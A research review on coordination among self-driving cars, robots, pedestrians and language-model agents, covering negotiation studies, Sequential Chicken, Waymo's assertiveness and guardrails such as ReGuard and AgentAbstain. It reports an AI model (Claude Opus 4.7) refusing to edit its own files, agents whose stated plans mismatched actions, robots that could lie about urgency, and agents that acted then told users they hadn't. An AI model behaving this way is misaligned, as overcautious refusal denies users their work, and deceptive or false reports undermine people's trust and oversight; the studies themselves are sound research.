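Each agent used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to drive a car in a simulator. A program gave the agent a written description of what it could see. Every half second of simulated time, the agent reasoned about the situation, chose a command such as "slow down", and wrote a message to nearby cars. The researchers judged the agents by their combined success, so the agents had little reason to deceive each other.

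In three of the six scenes, one agent could warn another about something the other couldn't see. In the other three, the agents' plans conflicted and they had to negotiate, for example over a highway merge.

Some agents drove without any practice. Others practised each scene up to 60 times and added what they learned to their instructions. In one method, each agent reviewed its own failures and wrote down lessons. In debriefing, the researchers' new method, agents that had failed to cooperate discussed what went wrong and agreed on a joint strategy.

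The table shows results for one scene with a hidden danger (the red light) and the three negotiation scenes. The first number in each cell is the share of agents that collided, and the second is the share that reached their destination in time. The rest ran out of time.

| Agents | Red light | Overtaking | Highway merge | Highway exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No practice, silent | 93%, 7% | 90%, 7% | 100%, 0% | 33%, 66% |
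| No practice, talking | 60%, 39% | 88%, 12% | 67%, 33% | 53%, 47% |
| Own lessons, silent | 94%, 6% | 33%, 37% | 15%, 84% | 33%, 67% |
| Own lessons, talking | 38%, 48% | 56%, 43% | 20%, 80% | 54%, 46% |
| Debriefing, talking | 0%, 93% | 3%, 96% | 7%, 93% | 18%, 81% |

Agents clearly benefited from talking at the red light, where one had information that another needed. Talking helped less reliably when agents had to negotiate. At the highway exit, agents that talked collided more often, whether or not they had practiced. Cui and colleagues conclude that silent agents generally did better in the two highway scenes, though agents without practice merged better when they talked. Results also varied a lot between training runs, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

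Debriefing produced by far the best results in these scenes. But Cui and colleagues tested it only with agents that could talk while driving, so it's unclear how much the messages contributed. If two agents have already agreed that the car on the highway will always slow down, they may not need to talk during the merge.

The agents struggled to understand each other's longer messages and eventually settled on short ones such as "hold" and "go". A shared code works well between cars that have practised together, but it could fail with a car from another company or a human driver who uses the same words differently.

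The agents were also far too slow for real traffic, taking about 10 seconds over each half-second decision. Cui and colleagues trained a much smaller model to imitate the debriefed agents, which cut the time to less than half a second. Much stronger models have appeared since GPT-4o-mini, so the results without practice are a poor guide to what current agents can do.

### Who has the more urgent errand?

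Cui and colleagues' agents work as a team, but the simulated robots in *GAMECHAT* (Mahadevan, Zhang and Chandra, 2025) each aim to arrive as soon as possible. Two robots approach a doorway or an intersection that only one can pass through at a time. Each is taking somebody to a hospital, an airport or a grocery store, and starts without information about the other's errand.

Each robot uses GPT-4o-mini to discuss whose errand is more urgent, sending at most four messages. The robot with the more urgent errand goes first at full speed. The other slows down just enough to arrive as the first one clears the gap. Until they agree, or if they never do, whichever robot would arrive sooner goes first.

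Mahadevan and colleagues ran 18 versions of each scene. A standard controller that prevents collisions but has no way to resolve a standoff got stuck in all 18 doorway runs and six of the intersection runs. A more advanced controller never got stuck, but the robot with the more urgent errand went first only half the time. The same was true of GameChat when the robots couldn't talk, but when they could, the one with the more urgent errand went first every time. None of the methods caused a collision.

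Talking added little delay. The conversations took 2.8 seconds on average, and the robots held them while moving. Even when they started talking only once a collision was imminent, both robots crossed the intersection and reached their goals in 11.9 seconds on average, compared with 11.6 seconds for GameChat without talking and 15.0 seconds for the more advanced controller.

The perfect record depends on the robots telling the truth. At the intersection, the robot that went first arrived about 1.6 seconds before the other, so a robot headed to the grocery store could gain time by claiming to be headed to the hospital. Mahadevan and colleagues attribute the correct agreements to language models being honest and cooperative by default, but acknowledge that a less cooperative agent could lie about its errand.

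They also prove that neither robot can gain by abandoning the fallback rule when the other follows it, but they don't prove that honesty in the conversation benefits a robot. For that claim, they rely on experiments in which people made small sacrifices for others nearby. These experiments are weak evidence about robots, because owners could instruct their robots to claim an emergency every time.

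Some earlier systems have robots bid to go first, which can penalize exaggeration. Mahadevan and colleagues object that an auction needs a central authority to run it fairly.

### Does the stated plan predict the action?

An agent can also announce a plan in good faith and then do something else. In Cui and colleagues' experiments, one group of agents learned by correcting their past commands and messages. The researchers noticed that these agents' messages didn't always match their driving, but didn't report how often this happened. The mismatch probably arose because the agents had revised old messages without testing the effects of the new ones. One limitation listed in the 2025 version of the study is the assumption that agents do what they say they will.

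Such a mismatch can occur because the model generates a command and a message together, then generates a new pair half a second later. Its input includes the earlier conversation, but nothing forces its new commands to match the commitments in its earlier messages.

GameChat handles this differently. Once the robots agree, ordinary code lowers the second robot's maximum speed to

(its distance from the gap × full speed) / (the other robot's distance + the robot's length)

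If both robots are 2 m from the gap and 0.2 m long, the second slows from 0.30 to 0.27 m per second and arrives just as the first clears it. The language model no longer controls whether the robot gives way, so it can't break the agreement by losing track of it or changing the plan. In effect, the code turns a nonbinding message into a commitment, though the other robot still has to rely on its partner running this code.

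The same approach could work for an agent that makes purchases. If the agent promises a supplier that it will hold an offer open until Friday, the program around the model could prevent the agent from withdrawing the offer before then.

When no code enforces an agent's promise, people need to know how often the agent keeps it. Suppose an agent waits at half of all junctions. It says "I'll wait" before 95% of the times it waits, but also before 30% of the times it goes. After a driver hears the message, the probability that the agent will wait is 0.95/(0.95 + 0.30), or 76%. At the four-way stop, going was worthwhile for the driver only if that probability was above about 85%, or 98% with a more realistic penalty for a collision. To reach 98%, the agent would have to say "I'll wait" before only about 2% of the times it goes.

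A fair test of whether an agent keeps its promises would include situations where it gains by breaking them, because an agent that keeps its promises to teammates may not keep those it makes to a rival.

Many language-model agents also write out their reasoning before they act, which gives developers another stated plan to read. A developer can test whether the written plan guides the action by editing the plan and checking whether the action changes. Jeon and colleagues ran a similar test on driving networks by altering the networks' internal forecasts.

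Being easy to read also puts an agent at a disadvantage when the observer is an opponent. Shi and colleagues suggest that a robot facing an adversary may benefit from deliberately ambiguous motion. In the bicycle sale, a seller who can tell that the buyer would pay $480 has little reason to accept $415.

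## What happens when people learn that a car will always yield?

If a car stops for anyone who gets in its way, people who notice this no longer need to wait for it. In *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, Millard-Ball (2016) predicted that self-driving cars would face this problem in busy city centres, and compared crossing the street to the game of chicken. In chicken, two drivers speed toward each other and the one who swerves loses, but both lose more if neither swerves.

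Millard-Ball argues that pedestrians usually give way to cars today, even when they have the right of way, because they have far more to lose in a collision and the driver might be drunk or distracted. A self-driving car is neither, and its makers program it to obey the law and avoid risk. Pedestrians could therefore cross wherever they liked, and cyclists could ride in the middle of the lane. UC Santa Cruz's *Pedestrians may run rampant in a world of self-driving cars* quotes him describing the passenger's experience as "like driving down a street filled with unaccompanied five-year-old children".

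The argument depends on several assumptions. The car must see the pedestrian early enough to brake, so the argument doesn't apply to fast roads or blind corners. The car must also follow the law more strictly than human drivers do. The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars into Traffic Jam Hell* points out that Millard-Ball also assumes pedestrians can tell which cars are self-driving. While self-driving and human-driven cars share the streets, pedestrians who aren't sure which kind is approaching may keep waiting.

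### How small a threat would make people wait?

Suppose a pedestrian and a car reach a crossing at the same moment. Either one loses 2 seconds by yielding, and a crash is as bad for each as losing 1,000 seconds. The table gives these losses in seconds, with the pedestrian's first.

| | Car yields | Car presses on |
|---|---|---|
| **Pedestrian yields** | 2, 2 | 2, 0 |
| **Pedestrian goes** | 0, 2 | 1,000, 1,000 |

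If the car presses on with probability *p*, the pedestrian loses 1,000*p* on average by going and always loses 2 by yielding. The two losses are equal when *p* is 0.002, so the pedestrian is indifferent if the car presses on 0.2% of the time. If the car never presses on, the pedestrian always goes, and the car loses 2 seconds at every encounter or, if people keep arriving, doesn't move at all.

The robots that froze in crowds had planners that didn't account for people making room. Here, the pedestrian steps out only because the car always yields, so even predicting this perfectly doesn't help the planner.

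A serious injury is far worse than losing 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. If it is instead treated as equal to losing a million seconds, or about 12 days, the pedestrian would wait if the car pressed on more than twice in a million encounters. Human drivers probably lapse more often than that, so it also matters whether people can recognise self-driving cars. Suppose a pedestrian mistakes a human-driven car for a self-driving one once in 100 crossings, and a human driver fails to stop once in 1,000. The pedestrian's risk is then 10 in a million, which is too high to justify stepping out.

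A company can't create this deterrent just by announcing that its cars will sometimes keep going, because pedestrians need a reason to believe the threat. Once somebody is in the road, the car loses 2 seconds by stopping and 1,000 by not stopping, so a car that decides at that moment will always stop. Millard-Ball remarks that a good way to win at chicken is to behave like a sociopath who would rather die than lose, which self-driving cars can't do. To make the threat credible, the company would have to program the car in advance to sometimes keep going.

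Pedestrians would also have to know about it, and they couldn't easily learn it from experience. To rule out with 95% confidence that the car fails to yield 0.2% of the time, someone would need to see it yield about 1,500 times in a row. What people believe about a car therefore depends heavily on its reputation, including what its maker says about it.

### Sequential Chicken

Like the four-way stop, the one-shot game has an equilibrium in which both players choose at random whether to go or yield. Each goes 0.2% of the time, so in 99.6% of encounters they both yield and waste time. Real encounters rarely end this way, because people approaching a crossing have several seconds to see what the other person is doing.

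In 2018, Charles Fox and colleagues proposed Sequential Chicken, a model in which the players choose repeatedly as they approach each other. *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (Soni and Fox, 2026) explains the model and reports its first test with people and a real self-driving vehicle.

The model divides each player's path into squares. The car is *y* squares from the point where the paths cross, and the pedestrian is *x* squares away. On each turn *t*, both choose at the same moment whether to go slow, which moves them one square, or fast, which moves them two. Their choices lead to one of four new states:

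| | Pedestrian slow | Pedestrian fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Car slow** | v(y−1, x−1, t+1) | v(y−1, x−2, t+1) |
| **Car fast** | v(y−2, x−1, t+1) | v(y−2, x−2, t+1) |

Here *v* is a pair of numbers, the expected reward for each player from that state onward. The value of the present state, v(y, x, t), is the pair of rewards expected at the Nash equilibrium of the game in the table. The equation is recursive because each entry in the table is the value of another such game. The recursion ends when one player gets through or when both are within a square of the crossing point, which counts as a crash. Neither player can stop completely, so the game must eventually end in one of these ways. The program works backward from those endings, much as Fisac and colleagues' highway planner did. It measures all rewards in seconds, including the penalty for a crash.

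In a simplified version, the car and the pedestrian are tied and have ten turns to settle who goes first. If exactly one of them yields on a turn, that player loses 2 seconds and the contest ends. If both yield, both lose 2 seconds and remain tied. If both press on, they remain tied and lose no time on that turn. A tie after the last turn is a crash, and each loses 1,000 seconds.

Let *V* be the cost each player expects if the tie continues to the next turn, and let *q* be the probability that the other player yields now. Yielding costs 2 + q·V, because the tie continues if the other player yields too. Pressing on costs (1 − q)·V. In equilibrium the two must be equal, so

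q = 1/2 − 1/V

and the expected cost of being tied at the start of the turn is V/2 + 1.

| Turns left | Cost if the tie continues (*V*) | Chance that each player yields |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 seconds | 25% |
| 7 | 18 seconds | 44% |
| 4 | 127 seconds | 49% |
| 1 | 1,000 seconds | 49.9% |

At first there is plenty of time, so continuing the tie does little harm and both players mostly press on. As they get closer, a tie becomes more dangerous and yielding becomes more likely, but never certain. If the pedestrian knew that the car was about to yield, they would press on, and if they knew that the car would press on, they would yield. Each player stays willing to do either only because the other remains slightly unpredictable.

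In this version, about one tied encounter in 700 ends in a crash. If a crash counts as a loss of a million seconds and the players have 20 turns, the figure falls to about one in 700,000. In real encounters, as Soni and Fox point out, one player is nearly always slightly ahead and would go first if both knew each other's positions and speeds exactly. They play chicken only when neither can tell who is ahead.

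### Twenty crossings in front of a real vehicle

Soni and Fox asked 27 volunteers to each cross the path of OpenPodcar2, a small one-passenger self-driving vehicle, 20 times. Every half second, the vehicle estimated when it and the pedestrian would reach the point where their paths crossed. If the two times were close, it used Sequential Chicken to decide whether to keep its speed or halve it. The volunteers had read beforehand that the vehicle, like a human driver, would either let them pass or try to pass in front of them.

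To prevent injuries, the researchers capped the vehicle's speed at 0.2 metres per second and made participants place one foot on every floor tile, which slowed them to between a third and a quarter of their usual pace. An experimenter rode in the vehicle holding a switch that cut the power when released. If the experimenter had to release it, the participant counted as "dead" and failed that crossing.

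The recordings contained 572 moments of conflict, and pedestrians won 57% of them. That percentage is weak evidence of who would win on a street, because the experimenter started the vehicle closer to the crossing point after each pedestrian win and further away after each loss. This produced many close contests but also pushed the results toward an even split.

How people yielded is more informative. Hardly anyone had yielded at 4 m from the crossing point. As people came closer, the share who had yielded rose along an S-shaped curve, as the model predicts. The model fitted less well in the last metre, where it gives a 50% chance of yielding but nearly everyone yielded. Few people reached the last metre without having already yielded.

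The model fit best when it treated a crash as only as bad for pedestrians as losing 3 seconds. In the one-shot game, a pedestrian who saw a crash that way would step out unless the car pressed on at least two thirds of the time. People obviously value their safety more than this, so the figure must measure something else. The vehicle was unlikely to hurt anyone at 0.2 metres per second, and participants knew that the experimenter could stop it. The model also counts two players in the same square as a crash even if they don't touch, so the 3 seconds may partly reflect the discomfort of a near miss.

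The experimenter made three emergency stops. The participants involved said afterwards that they had been testing the experimenter on purpose and wouldn't have been so aggressive without the safety switch. They acted more aggressively because they expected somebody to stop the vehicle, which directly supports Millard-Ball's argument, though the evidence comes from very few people.

The experiment is weaker evidence that a threat makes people wait. All participants faced the same type of controller, and none faced a car that always yielded, so the experiment has no comparison group. Earlier tests in virtual reality allowed simulated collisions at more realistic speeds, but participants' behaviour in them also implied that they put surprisingly little weight on avoiding a crash. Other models may also explain the data. *Pedestrian Models for Autonomous Driving Part II* (2020), a review of the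 field, describes one in which the pedestrian and the car play a leader-follower game, and the pedestrian can step around the car as well as slow down or continue.

### Should a car threaten pedestrians?

A car that follows Sequential Chicken must occasionally keep going when the pedestrian does too, or its threat not to yield isn't credible. The obvious objection is that the car would injure people to save time.

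The threat also can't deter people who don't know about it, such as a small child or somebody looking at a phone. Suppose a fleet has 100,000 conflicts with pedestrians a day, and in 1% of them the pedestrian hasn't noticed the car. If the cars keep going 0.2% of the time, they hit two of these people every day. Even if everyone else waits, the fleet saves at most 2 seconds per conflict, or about 56 hours of driving a day. Human drivers already impose a similar risk through carelessness, which the law treats as a fault, but a company that programmed its cars to do this would be choosing to hit people.

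Soni and Fox propose that cars could intrude on people's personal space instead. Coming uncomfortably close is a much smaller penalty than a collision, so the car has to impose it more often. To deter a pedestrian who would lose 2 seconds by waiting, the car has to press on 20% of the time if a close pass feels as bad as losing 10 seconds. If it feels only as bad as losing 3 seconds, the car has to press on two thirds of the time, and close passes become routine. People who are entitled to cross would suffer them too.

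Close passes also leave less room for error at higher speeds. A vehicle moving at 0.2 metres per second takes 5 seconds to cover the last metre to a pedestrian, but at 5 metres per second, a modest speed for a car, it takes 0.2 seconds. Soni and Fox haven't yet measured how much of the deterrent effect comes from discomfort and how much from fear of a collision. If people learned that the car always stopped just short of them, they might also no longer mind.

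Cities could impose the penalty themselves. Scientific American's *How Pedestrians Will Defeat Autonomous Vehicles* describes three futures that Millard-Ball considered. In one, pedestrians take over city centres and cars drop their passengers at the edge. In another, governments put up fences and fine people who cross illegally. In the third, people keep driving themselves because self-driving cars are too slow.

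A fine can deter pedestrians as the threat of a crash does, but without injuring anyone. If a pedestrian values their time at $18 an hour, 2 seconds are worth one cent, and a $50 fine would make waiting worthwhile if the chance of being fined were above 1 in 5,000. However, enforcement would make streets less pleasant to walk in, and Millard-Ball doesn't assume that cities should keep cars moving fast. He suggests they could use the change to create streets designed for pedestrians.

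Self-driving cars could also exploit each other. Millard-Ball notes that one car could cut in front of another, relying on it to brake, and that this could make congestion worse.

### Do people treat machines worse than people?

The pedestrians in Millard-Ball's model cross whenever it benefits them, but many real people would feel bad about taking advantage of a considerate driver. In *Algorithm exploitation* (2021), Karpus, Krüger and colleagues tested whether people show the same restraint toward machines. In nine online experiments, nearly 2,000 people each played a game once, for small sums of money, against either another person or an AI agent.

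In the Trust game, the first player can either end the game, giving both players 30 points, or trust the second player. If trusted, the second player can either give both players 70 points or take 100 and leave the first player with nothing. In the researchers' version of Chicken, both players get 70 points if they both yield and nothing if they both press on. If only one presses on, that player gets 100 and the other gets 20.

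The other three games vary the temptation to exploit a cooperative player. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by being selfish, whatever the other does. In the Stag Hunt, a player who expects the other to cooperate earns most by cooperating too, and so has nothing to gain from exploiting them. In the Reciprocity game, one player takes a risk to be kind, and the other then decides whether to return the kindness or keep all the money.

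| Game | Cooperated with a person | Cooperated with an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Trust (second player) | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 49% | 36% |
| Chicken | 69% | 56% |
| Stag Hunt | 86% | 80% |
| Reciprocity (last move) | 43% | 22% |

People cooperated less with machines than with humans in every game where they could profit from not cooperating. In the Stag Hunt, where they couldn't, the difference was small enough to be due to chance. This counts against the idea that people simply want to beat machines.

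Distrust doesn't explain the results either. In Chicken, 67% of participants expected a human opponent to yield, and 70% expected an AI agent to. Pressing on earns more on average here if the other player yields more than 40% of the time, so a selfish player should have pressed on against both. Many participants yielded anyway and gave up money, but they did so less often for an AI agent. In the Reciprocity game, people who had exploited an AI agent also reported feeling less guilty than those who had exploited a person.

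For traffic, the Chicken result is less reliable than the Trust result. When Karpus and colleagues repeated the Chicken game with different descriptions of the AI agent, more people yielded than before. They attribute this partly to less exploitation and partly to greater caution during the COVID-19 pandemic. The Trust result held up in the repeat experiments.

The AI agents also didn't always cooperate, because the researchers programmed them to cooperate only as often as people had. People might exploit a car more if it were known for always yielding. On the other hand, an AI agent has no use for money, while a robotaxi often carries a passenger who loses time. Karpus and colleagues haven't tested whether people act less selfishly when the machine represents a particular human who would be hurt.

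Researchers warn that telling the public that AI will always be benevolent could make it easier to exploit. LMU's *Humans are ready to take advantage of benevolent AI* quotes Ophelia Deroy, the philosopher who led their study, as saying that self-driving cars will cause traffic jams of their own if nobody lets them in.

The effect may depend on the country. The 2021 results came from American participants. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) reports results from the Trust game and the Prisoner's Dilemma with 600 people in Japan. In the Trust game, 66% of second players in Japan cooperated with a person and 56% with an AI agent. That difference could be due to chance, and it was much smaller than the American gap of 75% to 34%. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Japanese rates were 41% and 42%.

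People in Japan who exploited a machine also felt guiltier about it than people in the United States who did, rating their guilt at 2.5 on average on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 0.7. This fits the idea that guilt restrains people, although the researchers hadn't planned a specific test of it. They didn't run Chicken in Japan, and a somewhat larger study might have found a little exploitation there too.

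Machines may also get more cooperation by being less accommodating. *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* reports an experiment in which 1,152 people talked to AI agents before playing similar games with them. The agents were selfish, cooperative or fair, and only the fair ones got people to cooperate about as often as they do with other people.

### Waymo makes its cars more assertive

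For years, Waymo's robotaxis were known for yielding. Bindley (2025), in *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, reports that drivers who reached a stop sign at the same time as a Waymo could count on it to wait. One regular passenger in San Francisco avoided taking them downtown. Her car had once spent several minutes stuck behind a double-parked vehicle while someone unloaded furniture.

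By late 2025, Waymo had changed this. Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management, told Bindley that the company had been trying to make the cars "confidently assertive". He said this was necessary to expand on San Francisco's busy streets, and that overly passive cars disrupt traffic. Bindley doesn't quote him saying that people were exploiting the cars.

Bindley explained the difference in a radio interview, KRWG's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025). A Waymo that reached a stop first had become more likely to take its turn. This differs from the threat in Sequential Chicken because a car can go promptly when it is first and still stop for anybody in its way. It works like leading at the four-way stop, but a pedestrian can also lead by stepping into the road first, and this kind of assertiveness doesn't help the car when that happens.

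People also reported that the cars were breaking rules. In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo after an illegal U-turn. Others saw the cars change lanes without signalling or roll through stop signs, though Waymo says it designs them to stop fully. One man was surprised when a waiting Waymo began to accelerate just after he walked past the front of it. Ludwick wouldn't discuss individual incidents, but he said the company designs its cars to respect the rules of the road and that those rules sometimes conflict. For example, a car stuck behind a delivery truck must either cross a double yellow line or block traffic, and Waymo's cars now cross the line.

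*As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation, published around the beginning of June 2026, that found hundreds of reported incidents in which Waymo's cars had allegedly failed to yield to pedestrians, entered construction zones, got in the way of emergency crews or driven into flooded streets. Waymo replied that these were a tiny fraction of its millions of rides. The reports don't show that assertiveness was the cause, because some describe cars that were too bold and others describe cars that stalled. By then, California had adopted rules that let police issue citations to the companies that operate driverless cars.

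California's freeway ban on Waymo took effect on 11 November 2026, when the state's Department of Motor Vehicles cited an "imminent hazard to public safety". Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reports that the department based the ban on the encounter with the highway patrol on 6 November and on three Waymos entering a construction closure on Highway 101. Waymo said nobody was hurt at the construction site. It also stopped using freeways elsewhere in the country. Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, reports that it had used them in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin.

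On 19 November, Waymo filed separate recalls over closed freeway lanes and police hand signals. They covered all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). The federal recall notice lists at least eight incidents with closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November (Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*). Waymo updated its software on 6 November to make these incidents less common, but a few days later three more cars drove into lanes that workers had closed with cones.

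The freeway ban and the recalls came about a year after Waymo made its cars more assertive, but none of these reports lists assertiveness as a cause. The recall notice describes a failure to recognise and avoid closed lanes. Hogan attributes the problems to unusual situations in which police or road workers temporarily replace the normal rules. A more timid car might have stopped at the cones, but only if it had recognised them.

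### Waymo's crash record

Waymo reports that its cars drove over 270 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas through June 2026. They had 841 (82%) fewer crashes with injuries than average human drivers would have had over the same distance, which implies about 185 crashes instead of about 1,025. Crashes with serious injuries or deaths were 95% less common, which implies about three instead of 58. These figures count crashes regardless of who was at fault.

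TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* reports an independent study of roughly 50 million miles in which Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

When Bindley wrote about the more assertive cars in December 2025, Waymo's reported reduction in serious crashes was 91%. It was later 95%, so there is no sign in that figure that assertiveness made the cars more dangerous. But the later figure also covers earlier, more timid driving, and it includes only three serious crashes, so two more would have brought it back to 91%. Crash statistics also leave out much of what people complained about, such as illegal U-turns and blocked fire engines.

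Loupia (2026) notes in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* that Waymo's advantage over human drivers is greater in crashes with pedestrians and cyclists. This supports one of Millard-Ball's assumptions, because pedestrians who step in front of these cars have good reason to expect them to stop.

### Do people take advantage of robotaxis?

Field evidence is much thinner than the laboratory evidence. Soni and Fox write that pedestrians quickly learn they can push in front of a robot that always stops, and they cite a 2019 video analysis of how people behave around automated road transport systems. Bindley compares Waymo's cars to a nice guy who is tired of people taking advantage of him. Her evidence is a set of individual stories, which show that other drivers could go first at stop signs but not how many did so deliberately because the car was a Waymo.

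A better test would compare how often people step in front of robotaxis and human-driven cars at the same crossings, with the cars at the same distance and speed. It would also need to separate people who have the right of way from those who don't, since a pedestrian on a marked crossing isn't exploiting a car by making it stop. Repeating the count over several months would show whether people step out more as they get used to the cars. San Francisco would be a good place for this because Waymo's cars are common there and easy to recognise. Researchers could also check whether people became more careful after Waymo changed how its cars drive.

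## When should a language-model agent act, ask, or refuse?

A language-model agent can get stuck much as a robot does in a crowd. In early 2026, researchers building a set of machine-learning tasks found that Claude Opus 4.7, then Anthropic's flagship model, sometimes wrongly treated the files in its own workspace as untrusted code that needed a malware check. It refused to edit them and so made no progress. The researchers dealt with this by telling every agent at the start that the files belonged to it (*1GC-7RC*, 2026).

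The frozen robot also judged every way forward unsafe, but its mistake was not expecting people to make room, whereas Opus 4.7 was mistaken about files. Refusal is most like freezing when an agent gives up on a task that the user could have unblocked with a one-line answer, because in both cases the way forward depends on someone else's cooperation. Other refusals have no counterpart in crowd navigation. For example, an agent is right to refuse when a user asks for help with a crime.

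### When stopping does harm

An agent can safely decline to send an email because the user can still send it later and nothing else happens in the meantime. Stopping does harm when a process is already under way.

Suppose an account holds $500, its owner wants the balance to stay above $400, and a $150 subscription renews tomorrow. If an agent refuses to touch the account, the subscription will renew and the balance will fall to $350. Canceling the renewal would keep it at $500. Most guardrails, which are programs that check a model's inputs or outputs and block the dangerous ones, would not flag the refusal, because the agent took no action.

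The order of an agent's steps can also determine whether it can stop safely. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang et al., 2026) describes agents that had to cancel a flight and book a window seat on the next one. Some cancelled first and only then found that no suitable seat existed, so stopping at that point left the traveller without a flight. If they had checked for a seat first, they could have stopped with the original booking intact.

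### A guardrail that looks ahead

*From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland et al., 2025) argues that guardrails should predict where an agent's actions lead and steer it away from harm, instead of only blocking what looks dangerous. The paper adapts the safety filter, which engineers already use for cars and robots, to agents that read and write text. Its coauthors include Fisac, whose highway planner appeared earlier.

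The designer first defines a failure margin, ℓ(s), which measures how far the world is from failure in state *s*. It is positive while things are safe and negative once they have gone wrong. In the account example, it is the balance minus $400. The safety value of a situation is then

V(z) = max over policies of [min over future times t of ℓ(s_t)]

Here *z* is the agent's internal summary of what it has read and done so far. The inner part finds how close each policy comes to failure at its worst point, and the outer part picks the policy that stays furthest from failure. The smallest margin is −50 if the agent refuses to touch the account and 100 if it cancels the renewal, so today *V* is 100. Once the renewal has gone through, *V* is −50 and the agent can no longer prevent the failure.

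To judge a single action *a*, the filter calculates

Q(z, a) = min{ℓ(next state), expected V from then on}

The monitor allows the action if *Q* is above zero. Otherwise, the fallback policy replaces it with the action that has the highest *Q*. The monitor allows a $60 purchase today because the balance would be $440 and the agent could still cancel the renewal. It blocks a $120 purchase, which would leave $380. A guardrail that treated the renewal as fixed would block even the $60 purchase, and the account would still end up below the line.

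Nobody can calculate these values exactly for an agent that works in text, so Pandya and colleagues trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, to estimate them. It tried actions in a simulator, observed the margin after each one, and adjusted its estimate of *Q* toward

(1 − γ) · ℓ(next state) + γ · min{ℓ(next state), best Q from there}

Setting γ to 0.99 gives the immediate margin a small weight of its own, which ensures that standard reinforcement learning methods can find a stable answer. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the training treats each token as an action. It allows only tokens to which the original model assigns a reasonably high probability, because a model trained for safety alone may start writing gibberish.

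The resulting guardrail, ReGuard, doesn't need access to the inner workings of the agent it protects, so the same copy can protect different models.

### Driving, shopping and giving advice

In the driving test, the model read a description of the scene and steered a simulated car left, right or straight ahead past two round obstacles. The car moved at a constant speed, so it couldn't stop. The table shows what happened when each guardrail did all the steering.

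| Guardrail | Reached the goal | Crashed or left the road |
|---|---|---|
| Filter that knows the exact positions | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Trained on a language model's verdict on each action | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5, with minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |
| Three other general models | 22–23% | 70–77% |

ReGuard had trained on this task for 66 hours, while the general models had only written instructions, and much stronger models exist now. The third row is a fairer comparison because that guardrail also trained on the task, though it learned from a language model's labels of which actions were safe. When the same method learned from the filter that uses the exact positions, it reached the goal 81.9% of the time, so the guardrail's weakness was the quality of those labels.

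Pandya and colleagues then let the guardrails intervene only when their monitors predicted trouble. They compared ReGuard with a version of Llama Guard, Meta's guardrail, that they had trained to recognise when the next action would cause a crash and that could respond only by stopping. Llama Guard had the lowest failure rate because stopping ended the simulation, but the cars it protected reached the goal no more often than unprotected ones. Similarly, the cautious robot in the Caltech cafeteria had a perfect safety record because it stood still, although, unlike the simulated cars, it could actually stop. Giving Llama Guard a recovery policy hardly helped, because its warnings came too late for the car to steer away.

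In the shopping test, the agent could remove up to five items from a cart to bring it under $50 before checkout. ReGuard succeeded with seven of eight starting carts, while the untrained Llama models succeeded with four or five. GPT-4o also succeeded with seven, so a capable general model may not need special training for a task this simple.

In the third test, the guardrail gave written advice to a driver played by another language model. The driver reached the goal in 84.9% of runs with ReGuard's advice and 82.4% with advice from the untrained version. When the driver listened only to advice that seemed urgent, those figures fell to 53.3% and 42.9%. The researchers had supplied the guardrail with the steering direction, so this test measured only how well it got the driver to follow.

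ReGuard's monitor also overestimated how well the fallback policy could recover, flagging only 56% of the actions after which that policy failed. Pandya and colleagues offer no formal safety guarantee, and their method needs a simulator that shows the true consequences of each action. It is easier to simulate a bank balance than a customer taking offence. The filter also protects only what its designer included in the margin. Cancelling the renewal, which is a good recovery for a film subscription, would be a terrible one for health insurance.

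### Guardrails for conversations

*Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2026) makes a similar argument about education, therapy and care. Harm in these settings often builds up over many replies that each seem acceptable, so the paper argues that a guardrail should control the whole conversation.

The Grounded Observer system checks each draft reply against a set of rules before the user sees it. For example, a rule might require an empathy score of at least 0.50 when the user seems frustrated. With a tolerance of 0.05, a draft that scores 0.47 passes, while one that scores 0.21 goes back for rewriting. If no draft passes, the system can use a prepared fallback reply.

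Ramnauth and colleagues have used the system for small talk, for autism therapy at home, and to help calm pupils in schools. They report that it reduced drift into unwanted behaviour. These deployments tested how the system checks and rewrites replies, using rules that can take earlier replies into account. They propose extending it to predict where a reply will lead, as ReGuard does. In their example, a user hints at suicide and the model kindly suggests getting some rest. The reply breaks no obvious rule but could leave the person in danger. They acknowledge that their system gives no formal guarantee.

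### Do agents stop at the right time?

AgentAbstain measures both acting too readily and holding back too much. It contains 263 pairs of tasks, and the two tasks in each pair differ in one detail. The agent should act in one version but refuse or ask in the other, because of a problem such as a missing instruction or a conflicting record. An agent that always acts or always refuses gets no pairs right.

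Across 17 models, agents acted in 80.6% of the tasks where they should have acted, and held back in 59.1% of the tasks where they should have held back. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both versions of a task right in 59.5% of pairs. Rashness was a bigger problem than freezing on these tasks. Agents were no more careful when a task would change something, such as a booking, than when it required only a report.

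When the warning sign appeared partway through a task, 74% of the agents that failed to stop had already seen it. In 2.6% of all the runs where agents should have held back, they took the action and then told the user they hadn't. Liu and colleagues consider this the most dangerous failure, because the user has no reason to check for damage.

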